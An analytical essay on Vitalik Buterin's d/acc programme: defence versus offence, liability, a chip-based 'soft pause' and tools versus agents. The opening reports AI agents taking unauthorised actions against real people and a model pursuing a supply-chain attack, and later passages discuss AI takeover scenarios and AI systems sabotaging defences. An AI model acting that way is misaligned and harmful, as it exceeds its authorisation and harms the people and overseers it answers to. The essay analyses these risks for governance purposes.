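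The defensive argument also depends on the model doing what defenders ask. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. A defender who gives such a model access to important systems takes on a risk that an ordinary scanner doesn't pose.

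### Fields where attackers may stay ahead

The idea that general capability is defensive fits software well, because a developer can test a fix, copy it at no cost and send it to millions of machines. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defenders in biology have none of these advantages. Developing a cure for an engineered germ takes longer than making and releasing the germ, which meanwhile spreads by itself. Many viruses still have no cure. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that developers should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

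Hendrycks and colleagues criticise people who want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, partly on the grounds that AI favours defence. They consider that position neither credible nor coherent. Critics who call d/acc a cover for faster AI and weaker regulation object to the same use of the defence argument, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't attribute it to d/acc. They don't want to stop AI development either, and they dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unworkable. They want states to compete while keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

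*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Buterin's 2023 essay and is pessimistic about defensive acceleration, partly because it predicts that companies will openly release models that help people make biological weapons, which look much easier to make than to defend against. That comparison is plausible, but it describes current technology, which d/acc aims to change.

The best reply on biology is to use defences that don't depend on identifying the germ. Air filters and the ultraviolet light that Balvi pays researchers to study could work against a new disease. People can install them in advance, so a slow search for a cure matters less. This is a strong reply for d/acc, but it does little to support the claim that general AI is defensive, because fitting air filters in schools doesn't require a stronger language model.

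Anthropic's conduct suggests that it regards biology as harder. It tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The models beat specialised tools without specific training. Anthropic then decided that Fable should pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and promised selected researchers fuller access in the following weeks. Biologists therefore had no equivalent of Project Glasswing's nine-week head start, although attackers couldn't freely use the withheld abilities either.

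Developers can also withhold dangerous data earlier, during training. The AI Security Institute found that filtering such data out of the training material for open protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect might not last if someone else trained the model further. Filtering is closer to what "differential" seems to mean, since the developer tries to build a model without the dangerous skill.

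Manipulation may favour attackers for a different reason. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, made the argument in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), five years before d/acc existed. Someone who wants an AI to change people's minds can easily check whether the targets now believe or do what was intended, and can use the results to train the AI to get better at it. A defensive AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest argument, and nobody has a clear test for that. More capable AI would therefore help the manipulator first. In software, by contrast, both sides can check their work by testing whether an attack succeeds and whether a patch blocks it.

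One could answer Dai with Community Notes, which relies on agreement across political lines and so doesn't need a definition of manipulation. It works reasonably well for public posts but offers much less protection against a chatbot that talks to one person for months in conversations nobody else sees.

### The case for building anyway

Defenders did gain in 2026. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as believing that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". His opinion deserves some weight despite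 where it appears, because he has used the model on one of the most widely used programs in the world.

Defenders also have a structural advantage, because developers can scan their code before they release it, which attackers usually can't do, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Software might eventually run out of flaws worth exploiting. The curl result is mildly encouraging, since a newer, stronger model found almost nothing in code that people had already checked thoroughly. The December test is a reason for caution, because a network can have weaknesses that its designers didn't plant.

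A defender of Anthropic would add that somebody was going to build such a model anyway, and the arrival of GPT-5.5 within weeks supports this. A careful company that builds one first can give it to defenders before others release something similar, which a company that abstains cannot do. This is a serious argument, and on the evidence of April and May it describes something that happened.

The argument also has no natural stopping point. The next model will find flaws that the last one missed, and a competitor will still be close behind. In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic described the new cyber abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It treated a danger created by building a more capable model as a reason to stay ahead in building them. Buterin's complaint that plan C tells the good guys to accelerate applies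 here almost word for word.

To show that the defensive aim constrains it, a developer would have to name in advance a result that would make it delay training the next model, such as a backlog of unpatched flaws above some level. The Glasswing announcements contain no such condition. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview and then which requests Fable would answer, but it had already trained both models. When it released Fable, it expected more capable models within months. Project Glasswing is a respectable example of the slowing Bostrom asked for in 2002, but Anthropic didn't slow anything by his stricter 2014 wording.

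## Which limits on AI Buterin accepts

In his January 2025 essay, Buterin answers people who worry about AI risk and proposes, with a condition, a limit that could interrupt training itself. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos and Fable could not do that.

Buterin calls their criticism the most compelling he received. They argue that if strong AI were half a century away, there would be time to build all the protective technology on d/acc's list. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, may be three years away, and superintelligence another three. On that schedule, speeding up good technology isn't enough. Somebody also has to slow down bad technology, which takes regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

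Buterin concedes that his first essay offered no strategy for this beyond "vague appeals" to avoid building risky forms of superintelligence. For d/acc's first thirteen months, followers who wanted to know what to slow down had little other guidance.

He then asks what regulation he would support in the "least convenient" world, where AI is very risky and could be only five years away. He doesn't claim that we live in that world, and later writes that superintelligence may take five years or fifty.

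### His doubts about regulation

The main AI regulation debated in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing and liability for the most expensive models. Many opponents of the bill, which the governor vetoed, called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from an existing model. He thought that even Llama 3, Meta's large open model, probably fell below the threshold.

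Buterin himself complains that the bill was "overfitted", meaning its drafters had tailored it too closely to the AI of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million. OpenAI's o1 did more of its computing while answering questions, so its training cost was a poorer guide to its abilities. This criticism is much milder than that of the bill's opponents. It concerns how legislators should measure danger, and someone who accepts it could still want a stricter law with a better measure. But Buterin adds that most regulation has the same fault, and anyone who opposes a particular AI rule can cite that remark.

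Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from AI safety laws by default. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence causes a catastrophe, because they make mistakes and have been willing to do frightening things in biology over the past half-century.

Buterin hesitates to accelerate even military technology that is arguably defensive. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he noted that Ukraine, which barely has a navy, had cheaply destroyed a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But he cautioned against concluding that d/acc should make every island impossible to attack. His reason was that someone who starts building weapons because of the war in Ukraine may find a year later that the war in the news is in Gaza.

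Buterin distrusts regulation, but he writes that his doubts are no reason to do nothing. He uses them to work out what a good rule requires. It shouldn't depend on how today's AI works, and it should be hard for armies to escape.

### Liability

Buterin's first proposal is to let people sue over the damage AI causes. Liability rules don't refer to any particular technology, so they are hard to tailor too closely to one, and he notes that libertarian-leaning economists often favour them for that reason. He admits that liability does nothing about militaries and others who are above the law.

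Buterin would start by making the users of AI pay for the damage it causes. It is often unclear how a developer's choices led to a particular harm, whereas the user decides what to do with the system. Users who had to pay for damage would also want AI that keeps responding to their intentions. Buterin compares such tools to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that a pilot wears or steers in Japanese cartoons. He contrasts them with a new, self-sustaining form of intelligent life, which he wants AI companies to avoid building. He would have the companies make tools today, connect those tools more and more closely to people through devices such as brain-computer interfaces, and end with a superintelligence that is part human.

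Another reason for starting with users is that companies might protect themselves from lawsuits by keeping their models closed, checking customers' identities and watching what they do, quietly agreeing with governments to restrict certain people, or refusing to serve whole regions. Buterin wants to avoid all of these, and a badly placed liability rule could unintentionally cause them.

Buterin considers it reasonable to make AI developers and deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) liable as well as users. A user may be poor or anonymous, and he accepts that somebody with enough money needs a reason to be careful. But he thinks people make too much of this problem, because the average customer of an AI company can pay damages and would demand products that don't expose them to ruin.

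Open-weight models complicate liability because their developers no longer control them. Buterin says the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that if they are open, deployer liability won't be very useful but won't do much harm either. He also suggests treating liability as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, the law can require them to use some of it, say 20%, for public purposes. The principle suits someone who wants to spread power, but it also gives developers a reason to publish dangerous models, which they cannot take back, because giving up control reduces their obligations.

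The proposal Buterin considers most in the spirit of d/acc would make the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it in the course of doing something catastrophic. This would apply even to people who may never have used AI. Laboratories, data centres and power companies would then have a strong reason to secure their systems in advance, and a water company might replace control software it has never updated. This would shorten *f*, the years of non-AI work that a defence needs in the earlier timing formula, without changing the speed of AI.

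Holding the owners of hacked equipment liable could do a lot of good, but AI developers would also find it the easiest of Buterin's proposals to accept, because the victims of the hack would share the damages. A lobbyist for an AI company could endorse this proposal as d/acc and ignore the others. Buterin himself proposes it alongside liability for users, deployers and developers.

All these versions share the weakness that courts act after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit can still make people careful beforehand, but only up to the amount they could lose. If a company worth $10 billion has a product with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and on purely financial grounds it would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed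 the whole risk. Looking for a richer defendant helps until the damage exceeds what anyone can pay, and nobody could sue at all if the harm killed everyone.

Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. A company that has paid for several small break-ins might fix the weakness that would have allowed a catastrophic one. This works only if small incidents happen first and have the same causes as the large one. Liability would do little against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

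### The soft pause

Buterin's second proposal is the soft pause, which he says he would choose if he became convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of people working as if in wartime could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

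Others had already suggested registering AI hardware and verifying where it is. Buterin describes a more elaborate version:

1. Manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that controls whether it can keep running. They leave consumer devices alone.
2. Once a week, the hardware needs a fresh signature (a code that only the signer can produce) from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
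3. If all three sign, the hardware runs for another week. If any one of them declines, it stops.

The signatures don't name a device, so one that works for one machine works for every machine, and whoever receives it can pass it on. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would make it hard for the three bodies to give them privately to a favoured army. This is how Buterin tries to deal with military exemptions. A government that orders data centres to shut down can exempt its own, but under this scheme there is no practical way to keep one machine running and stop the rest.

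Consumer hardware is exempt partly because the target is 90–99% rather than 100%. The people running the scheme therefore don't need to put spy chips in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. Buterin also expects the weekly check to be annoying enough that people would resist extending it to ordinary computers.

Buterin prefers this to the usual approach to controlling AI hardware, in which one country denies chips to its rivals. He singles out Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. If the world has to limit people, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to agree.

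Buterin cannot sensibly be called a deregulator if he wants a soft pause. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to test their models and take reasonable care, whereas the soft pause could switch off nearly all of their machines. It would also demand a real sacrifice from the owners of those machines, unlike most programmes that call themselves differential. Anyone who cites d/acc against all AI regulation has to leave out this part of Buterin's second essay.

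The condition weakens it, though. Buterin doesn't say what would convince him that liability is too weak, and the hardware takes years to spread. Suppose that from some date every new industrial AI chip contains the device, that nobody retires old chips, and that total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the share of computing power that the three bodies cannot stop is

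$$u(t) = g^{-t}.$$

If computing power doubles every year, it takes about 3.3 years to bring 90% of it under the scheme and 6.6 years to reach 99%. If it triples every year, the figures are 2.1 and 4.2 years. In Buterin's inconvenient world, superintelligence is five years away. If governments there wait two years for proof that liability has failed before they start fitting the chips, and computing power doubles every year, they will control 87.5% of it by the end of the five years, just short of his lower target of 90%. They could reach older chips sooner through registration and shutdown orders, but they would again be relying on laws that can exempt armies.

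Buterin says that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. If so, his reasoning supports building it before he is convinced that a pause will be needed. He could drop his high bar for building it while keeping the one for using it.

The signers would have a lot of power, which is awkward for a programme that distrusts central authority. All three must sign, so any one of them could stop, or threaten to stop, most of the world's AI. The design does prevent them from choosing who gets to continue, which is probably the abuse Buterin fears most. Governments would still have to agree to create the scheme. He suggests random inspections to check compliance, but a country that makes its own chips and hides a data centre could escape the scheme, and he says soldiers are the most likely to try.

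DeepSeek's $6 million model is also a problem for the soft pause. Buterin used it against SB 1047's cost threshold, but if a top-quality model is that cheap to train, even 1% of the world's computing power would allow a great many training runs. He would reply that the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology, especially in the early versions of each new approach. A cut also reduces how many copies of a model can run and how much each can think. He argues that having 10 to 100 times less computing power could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it. That seems plausible for the very largest systems, but the soft pause may do almost nothing about a small model that helps somebody design a germ.

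### When a pause would help

Even a pause that worked perfectly could come too early. In the earlier timing example, the danger arises after 6 units of AI progress, and the defence requires 4 units and then 3 years to deploy. Suppose AI advances 1 unit a year and, for simplicity, that the soft pause stops it completely for two years.

| Pause begins | Danger arrives | Defence is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
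| Never | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year of exposure |
| Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 year of exposure |
| Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 7 | Defence leads by 1 year |

A pause in year 2 delays both by the same amount, so the exposure doesn't change, but a pause in year 5 delays only the danger, as slowing AI after unit 4 did. Buterin wants to pause late, when nearly superintelligent systems begin to do things that risk catastrophe. That is better than pausing early, but it is too late for this danger if the warning comes after the AI has reached unit 6.

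The example assumes that people can deploy the defence without much AI. That is true of air filters but less true of software, where models may end up writing many of the patches. The signatures can't keep those models running while stopping the rest, so the scheme can't exempt defenders, just as it can't exempt armies. Defenders would have to use consumer hardware and whatever else the scheme doesn't cover.

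Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps with holes in them. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. He believes attempts to slow technology can work for a while, and he counts the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far. But he also believes that whoever cheats most skilfully gets ahead unless the world becomes totalitarian. He therefore sees a pause as a way to gain time for d/acc's defences. He reasons that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and d/acc's cyber, biological and information defences correspond to these threats.

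Buterin's two-year pause combines the two halves of Bostrom's principle sensibly, since slowing dangerous technology gives people time to build defences. But the programme depends on how good those defences can get. If no defence against some engineered disease is possible, or if defences against manipulation never catch up, the danger will remain when the pause ends. Someone who expects that will want a longer halt than Buterin offers, and d/acc has no mechanism for one.

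### His position in 2026

Buterin has since expressed a preference for slower AI without making it conditional on warning signs. In March 2026 he debated Verdon on a podcast, released as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he said he isn't against AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take people's individual circumstances into account. He also complained that in American cities some people build advanced technology while others nearby are homeless, and called this "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

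Buterin's wish for eight years instead of four is milder than a 90% cut in computing power, but it applies to the present. In the timing formula, it means about halving the speed of AI progress, *s*, which helps only against dangers that need more AI progress than the defences do. He evidently believes that the important dangers fit this description, or that institutions need the time regardless.

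By November, his preference for slowing was being reported to cryptocurrency investors. Francis (2026) wrote in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backs slowing the race to build AI data centres. The article was about AI-related tokens, whose price had fallen nearly 30% in a month. The phrase is Francis's, and it could mean anything from a moratorium on construction to a wish that companies would spend less.

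Even a strict moratorium on new data centres would be much weaker than the soft pause. It would stop computing power from growing but leave existing machines running, so companies could keep training models on them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the organisation Evitable, comes closer to Buterin's scheme in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). He thinks the voters who seemed angry about data centres in the 2026 American midterms really want a pause on AI, and he argues that stopping AI is possible but that people need to target the chips. Buterin had picked the same target almost two years earlier, but he would wait for a critical moment to act on it, while Krueger wants people to act now.

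Buterin's essay of 28 November 2026, which argues against Scott Alexander's plan C, helps explain why he hasn't simply joined the campaign for a pause. He describes two schools of thought. Some people expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution without replacing everything humans do, and he thinks they will naturally want everyone to share in it. Others expect that within three years superintelligent AI may be powerful enough to destroy the world. He says a person who sees companies that believe this build it at full speed anyway might naturally ask whether they are "some kind of death cult". He has only medium confidence in his own views, and thinks anybody with more is "totally crazy".

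The two outlooks call for different limits, and Buterin has proposals for each. EconoTimes reports that he presents quitting and publicly explaining why as one option for employees who find their company's work too dangerous. He also mentions two less confrontational options, leaving the field with dignity or working entirely on things that benefit society. An AI researcher would have to give up a great deal to do these things, so Buterin does ask some people to consider a sacrifice, though he doesn't make quitting a duty.

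But Buterin also sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that published weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. This position is attractive if AI is a second industrial revolution. But publishing the weights of ever stronger models looks reckless if AI could destroy the world in three years, and medium confidence in the first outlook isn't very reassuring.

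For the most powerful systems, Buterin suggests what EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", which physically splits a model's weights between countries to make it harder for one organisation to control them all. Like the three signatures, this requires several parties to cooperate before anyone can act. It limits who controls a model, but not how capable the model becomes or how fast it is developed, so a consortium of countries could still build a superintelligence this way as quickly as it liked.

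This does not mean that Buterin objects to a worldwide halt as such. The version of Plan C he criticises includes one, which the leading company would push for once it was ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and sides against Alexander, points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, which he calls plan A, and objects to people who campaign mainly or only for employees to quit. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. Buterin and Alexander disagree more about what careful people should do while there is no agreement to stop. Alexander would keep them inside the leading companies, while Buterin fears that each company would then see its rivals' progress as a threat and speed up.

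Buterin is sympathetic to publishing model weights, which makes the soft pause more important to his position than he suggests by raising it as a hypothetical. Suing a company after it has published a model doesn't remove the copies. The largest models still need industrial hardware to run at scale, so the pause's limit on chips could restrict them when the other limits no longer could. But it would have to be in place before a dangerous model's weights were published, and Buterin would turn to it only once liability looks too weak.

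## How proponents separate d/acc from unconditional techno-optimism

Liability and the soft pause are proposals for courts and governments. Most people who adopt the d/acc label will never control either, so they can differ from unconditional techno-optimists only in what they choose to build and fund. Some of the ways proponents describe this difference would change what a frontier AI company does, while others would change only how it talks about its work.

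The hosts of In The Clouds, a podcast about d/acc, describe e/acc as a narrow form of accelerationism. They say its followers firmly believe that superintelligence will solve poverty, illness and everything else, and dismiss anyone who wants to slow down as a "doomer". This is a difference in expectations, so a developer could give up e/acc's confidence about the future without changing any plans.

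### Direction and profit

Buterin's basic objection to accelerationists in 2023 was that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He thinks the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others. Nielsen observed that Buterin's essay doesn't reduce to one instruction, such as "stop", "go faster" or "maximize profit". That makes sense for technology in general, because a vaccine and a biological weapon call for opposite instructions. It is less helpful in a single hard case, because a follower must first decide which instruction applies. For example, an AI company can agree that direction matters and conclude that its next model is a step in the right direction.

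In 2025, Buterin wrote that d/acc's supporters should "not just build whatever", but build specific things that make the world safer and better. In the same essay, he made the list of those things much longer by adding an axis to his chart of defensive technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", because he had noticed that the two often overlap. Cheap medical imaging can help treat blood clots and connect brains to computers. Solar panels and batteries make a town more resilient and support economic growth. Research on viruses that linger in the body after Covid might matter for Alzheimer's disease.

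Some of these connections are speculative, but the overlap seems real. Hardly any founder would admit that their project doesn't help people thrive, so in the same essay Buterin became stricter about AI and more permissive about nearly everything else.

Unlike Andreessen, Buterin doesn't trust profit to select the right technologies. In 2023 he hadn't explained what would select them instead, as Nielsen complained. His partial answer by 2025 was to find better ways to fund public goods. He considers this essential to d/acc because spreading control removes many of the usual ways to make money. For example, a company that publishes its vaccine recipe for any hospital to use can't charge for exclusive access.

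One method he helped develop is quadratic funding. People donate to projects they value, and a shared pool tops up the donations. If a project's donors give amounts $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, the project ends up with

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2,$$

provided the pool is large enough. A hundred people who give $1 each therefore bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. Buterin concedes a common criticism, that the method quickly becomes a popularity contest and neglects obscure software on which everyone depends.

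His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to some outcome, and by how much. He thinks people handle such comparisons much better than large abstract questions. In one study, for example, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Each juror answers a small random sample of the comparisons, and competing AI models estimate all of them. The scheme then uses the weighted mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

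If these schemes work, they could produce defences sooner, which an appeal to developers' values is unlikely to do. But they don't make a dangerous project less profitable. A company deciding whether to train a larger model has the same costs and expected revenue no matter how much someone else spends on air filters. The tax on AI that Nielsen suggested would change that calculation.

### Why AI is the exception

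Buterin is close to Andreessen on technology in general. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he writes in the 2023 essay that arguments for slowing progress worry him deeply, and that delaying even one sector is risky because sectors depend on one another. He says the ideas behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s warning that population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, inspired China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilisation in India. He treats climate change as almost the only argument against technological progress, and doesn't expect even severe warming to kill everyone.

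Buterin's argument about the harm done by delaying technology would also count against slowing AI if AI were an ordinary sector. On AI, d/acc therefore differs from e/acc mostly because Buterin claims that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies. A founder who likes the rest of d/acc but sees AI as one more useful technology can accurately cite Buterin on the harm of delay.

Some of Buterin's audience may be more willing than he is to delay technology. In November 2023, he ran polls asking whether people would rather give someone a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to leave open to everyone, or delay it by ten years. The polls ran on three platforms with three different monopolists, and an overwhelming majority chose the delay every time. The result surprised him, and he wrote that he sometimes worries people have overcorrected and forgotten how large the benefits of technology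 are. People who answer polls like these aren't a representative sample, but the results suggest that distrust of central power can make people want slower technology, even though d/acc presents that distrust as part of a programme for acceleration.

It is less clear what an AI developer should do under the exception. Buterin wrote that AI calls for being "uniquely careful", which could mean delaying a model by a year or publishing a longer safety report with it. The exception changes a decision only when it comes with a rule. Buterin has proposed a few, including the soft pause, but the one that applies most directly to companies today concerns autonomy.

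### Tools and agents

Buterin wants companies to build "AI-as-tools" rather than "AI-as-highly-autonomous-agents" for now. A tool responds to a person's request, while a highly autonomous agent pursues a goal through many steps that nobody approves individually. His example of a tool comes from a story about a pandemic in 2042, in which an AI assistant on its owner's device recommends the safest restaurants. The assistant uses air-quality readings from thousands of other people, which cryptography keeps private, and the owner decides whether to go.

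CryptoSlate, another cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin considers enhancements closely tied to human users less risky than a superintelligence acting independently of people. He acknowledges that the enhancements might be irreversible and give the powerful more power, so he would prefer that an open-source movement focused on security lead the work rather than closed companies or venture capital funds.

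This distinction would cost AI companies more than the others would. Customers buy agents to get work done while they do something else. A company that followed Buterin's advice would have to stop training models to work alone for long periods, or require human approval so often that customers would notice. The rule is also easier to apply than the word "defensive", because nobody has to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It counts against building the kind of autonomy GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the December test, even if the same model finds thousands of flaws for defenders.

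The rule has a loophole, though, because replacing the person who approves each of a model's commands with a short program turns the model from a tool into an agent. A developer could sell the model as a tool, and many customers would then automate the approvals themselves because waiting for a person is slow. Buterin's best answer is to make users liable, which would give those customers a reason to keep supervising the model.

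Buterin has since returned to the same theme in a milder form. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. It also covers the risk of relying too much on automated systems, and why it may become more important to keep learning and thinking for oneself. This is sensible advice for users, but an AI company could also use it to advertise an agent.

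### Removing one element at a time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin also separates d/acc from related positions more systematically, by removing one element of the programme at a time and considering what remains.

Without its focus on defence, d/acc would be roughly "an e/acc, but decentralized", in which many people get powerful technology and no single group is in charge. Buterin accepts that this may prevent a world dictatorship by whichever group one fears. But he says it has no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AI. Many independent developers could each build a system that nobody controls.

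Without decentralisation, protection depends on central control. Buterin quotes an extreme scenario from Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He also includes much milder cases, such as resistance to public scrutiny of food and vaccines. He objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He thinks research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, though this remains disputed. He also points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a lasting political backlash.

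Without acceleration, people try to defend themselves by slowing technology down. Buterin thinks this sometimes works, and suggests that restraint is why European food is healthier than American food. But he rejects it as a lasting strategy, because delay does harm and gives cheats an advantage.

The method is strict when applied to frontier AI. A company that keeps a powerful model closed and chooses which defenders may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides defence but keeps control centralised. Publishing the weights spreads power but also gives attackers access to the model. Not building the model avoids both problems but gives up acceleration, at least for that technology, so none of these choices satisfies all of d/acc.

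Buterin's recent proposals are a way out of this difficulty. EconoTimes reports that his alternative to plan C combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Publishing a model does less harm if the defences are already working, so a developer who took the whole combination seriously would hold a dangerous model back until they were. A promise to wait would be a real constraint, but a developer who adopted only the part about public access would publish straight away.

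d/acc does exclude one common justification for building frontier AI. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". In his November 2026 essay, Buterin recalls Scott Alexander's older idea of an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in good hands than in bad ones. Alexander's example was logical debate, which works better for people who are right, whereas a punch lands equally hard whoever throws it. An air filter comes close to being asymmetric in this sense. A general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview doesn't.

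So a company can't appeal to d/acc and also argue that it should build the most powerful model because it is more careful than its rivals. According to EconoTimes, Buterin also objects that Plan C depends on guesses about whether anyone can align advanced systems with human values, whether safety commitments would survive intense competition, and whether rivals would cooperate with a company that had pulled ahead. This objection would change decisions at any company that uses its good intentions to justify moving fast.

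Buterin has argued, in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the world, that defensive technology would make it hard for a hostile AI to kill everyone. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI systems would be producing the defences in this scenario, and that the best of these systems would be allied with one another. They could fail to produce the one defence that mattered, or produce a bad version of it. Buterin's argument depends on there being several independent centres of power, and the post leaves open whether people can bring that about.

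Formal verification, which Buterin includes among d/acc's technologies, is a partial answer. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it, including an AI. For vaccines and other defences that can't be checked this way, d/acc would have to rely on AI systems that are independent of the leading ones and nearly as good. That probably means more organisations with frontier models, so someone who sincerely wants decentralised defence may have a reason to build another frontier model.

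### Supporters who describe their focus as "OFFENSE"

Buterin writes that some people who accelerate without defence "label themselves d/acc but helpfully describe their focus as 'OFFENSE'". This is good evidence that the label's meaning had drifted by January 2025, because Buterin coined the term and had every reason to hope it hadn't, and because the use he describes contradicts the word "defensive". He doesn't say how many people use it this way.

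The remark is weaker evidence that anyone was using the label as cover, because a person who announces a focus on offence gives up the respectability that "defensive" provides. Buterin also describes a more moderate group who are excited about "decentralized AI" and, in his view, pay too little attention to defence. This group is more relevant to the charge, because an outsider could easily mistake its members for followers of d/acc. But he doesn't claim that they use the label, and he doesn't connect either group with campaigns against regulation.

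Both groups kept decentralisation, which cryptocurrency developers valued long before d/acc. Buterin presents d/acc as an extension of crypto's values to other technologies and recruits from that community. Some recruits probably took d/acc to be a new name for what they already believed. Nobody can stop them from using the name, even if Buterin tells them they have left out half of the idea.

### The debate with Verdon

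Buterin and Verdon compared their positions on a16z crypto's podcast on 25 March 2026. Verdon runs Extropic, which develops computing hardware for AI. The other participants were Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, which makes software for building AI agents. Lazzarin has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

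a16z crypto's podcast summary describes e/acc as the view that people should go faster because "progress is the only path forward", a definition that forbids nothing. It describes d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully, or risk losing control", which also seems to forbid nothing, since every leading AI company claims to be careful. The summary leaves out the choice between kinds of technology, which is the main point of Buterin's essays, so the two views as described differ mostly in tone. Buterin made it easier than necessary to blur them by writing in his 2025 essay that "the only way out is forward", which is nearly the summary's definition of e/acc.

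In his own writing, Buterin supports further restrictions. He would discourage highly autonomous agents and technology that favours offence, and under some conditions he would switch off most of the world's AI hardware. Acting on the preference for later AGI that Coinlive reported from the debate would also mean training frontier models more slowly, which e/acc, as the podcast defines it, could never recommend.

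The two positions have much in common. Both assume that technology should keep advancing, and the a16z crypto notes list the importance of open source and decentralisation as a topic for both men, not as one side's position. The chapter on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally lasts about eighteen minutes, more than four times as long as "The core disagreement". "Should AI be slowed down?" gets about eight minutes in a discussion of over an hour and a half. Chapter titles are a crude guide, since people can disagree under any of them. The longest chapter covers autonomous agents and artificial life, a subject on which Buterin's preference for tools would require companies not to build a profitable product.

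Two weeks later, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) framed the same conversation around whether AI progress "can or should be steered". Whether it can be steered matters as much as whether it should, because if nobody can steer AI, d/acc's preferences about direction have no effect, and someone who holds them will in practice do what an e/acc supporter does. Buterin answers that people have steered technology before, for example to protect the ozone layer.

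## How agreement between opposed camps can lend cover

In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin guessed that Buterin's 2023 essay was the only thing that Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of AI doom, had both shared approvingly. He called this a "little miracle", since one camp wanted to speed AI up and the other to slow it down.

Praise from an opponent is more persuasive than praise from a friend. Suppose AI risk campaigners praise half of all careful plans but only one in twenty reckless ones. If an observer first thinks a plan is equally likely to be either, the campaigners' praise should make them think it is ten times as likely to be careful as reckless. But the campaigners praised an essay, and any company can adopt its label, d/acc. If careful and reckless companies are equally likely to do so, the label doesn't help an observer tell them apart. It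 still gives a reckless company cover if people trust the company because they remember who praised the essay.

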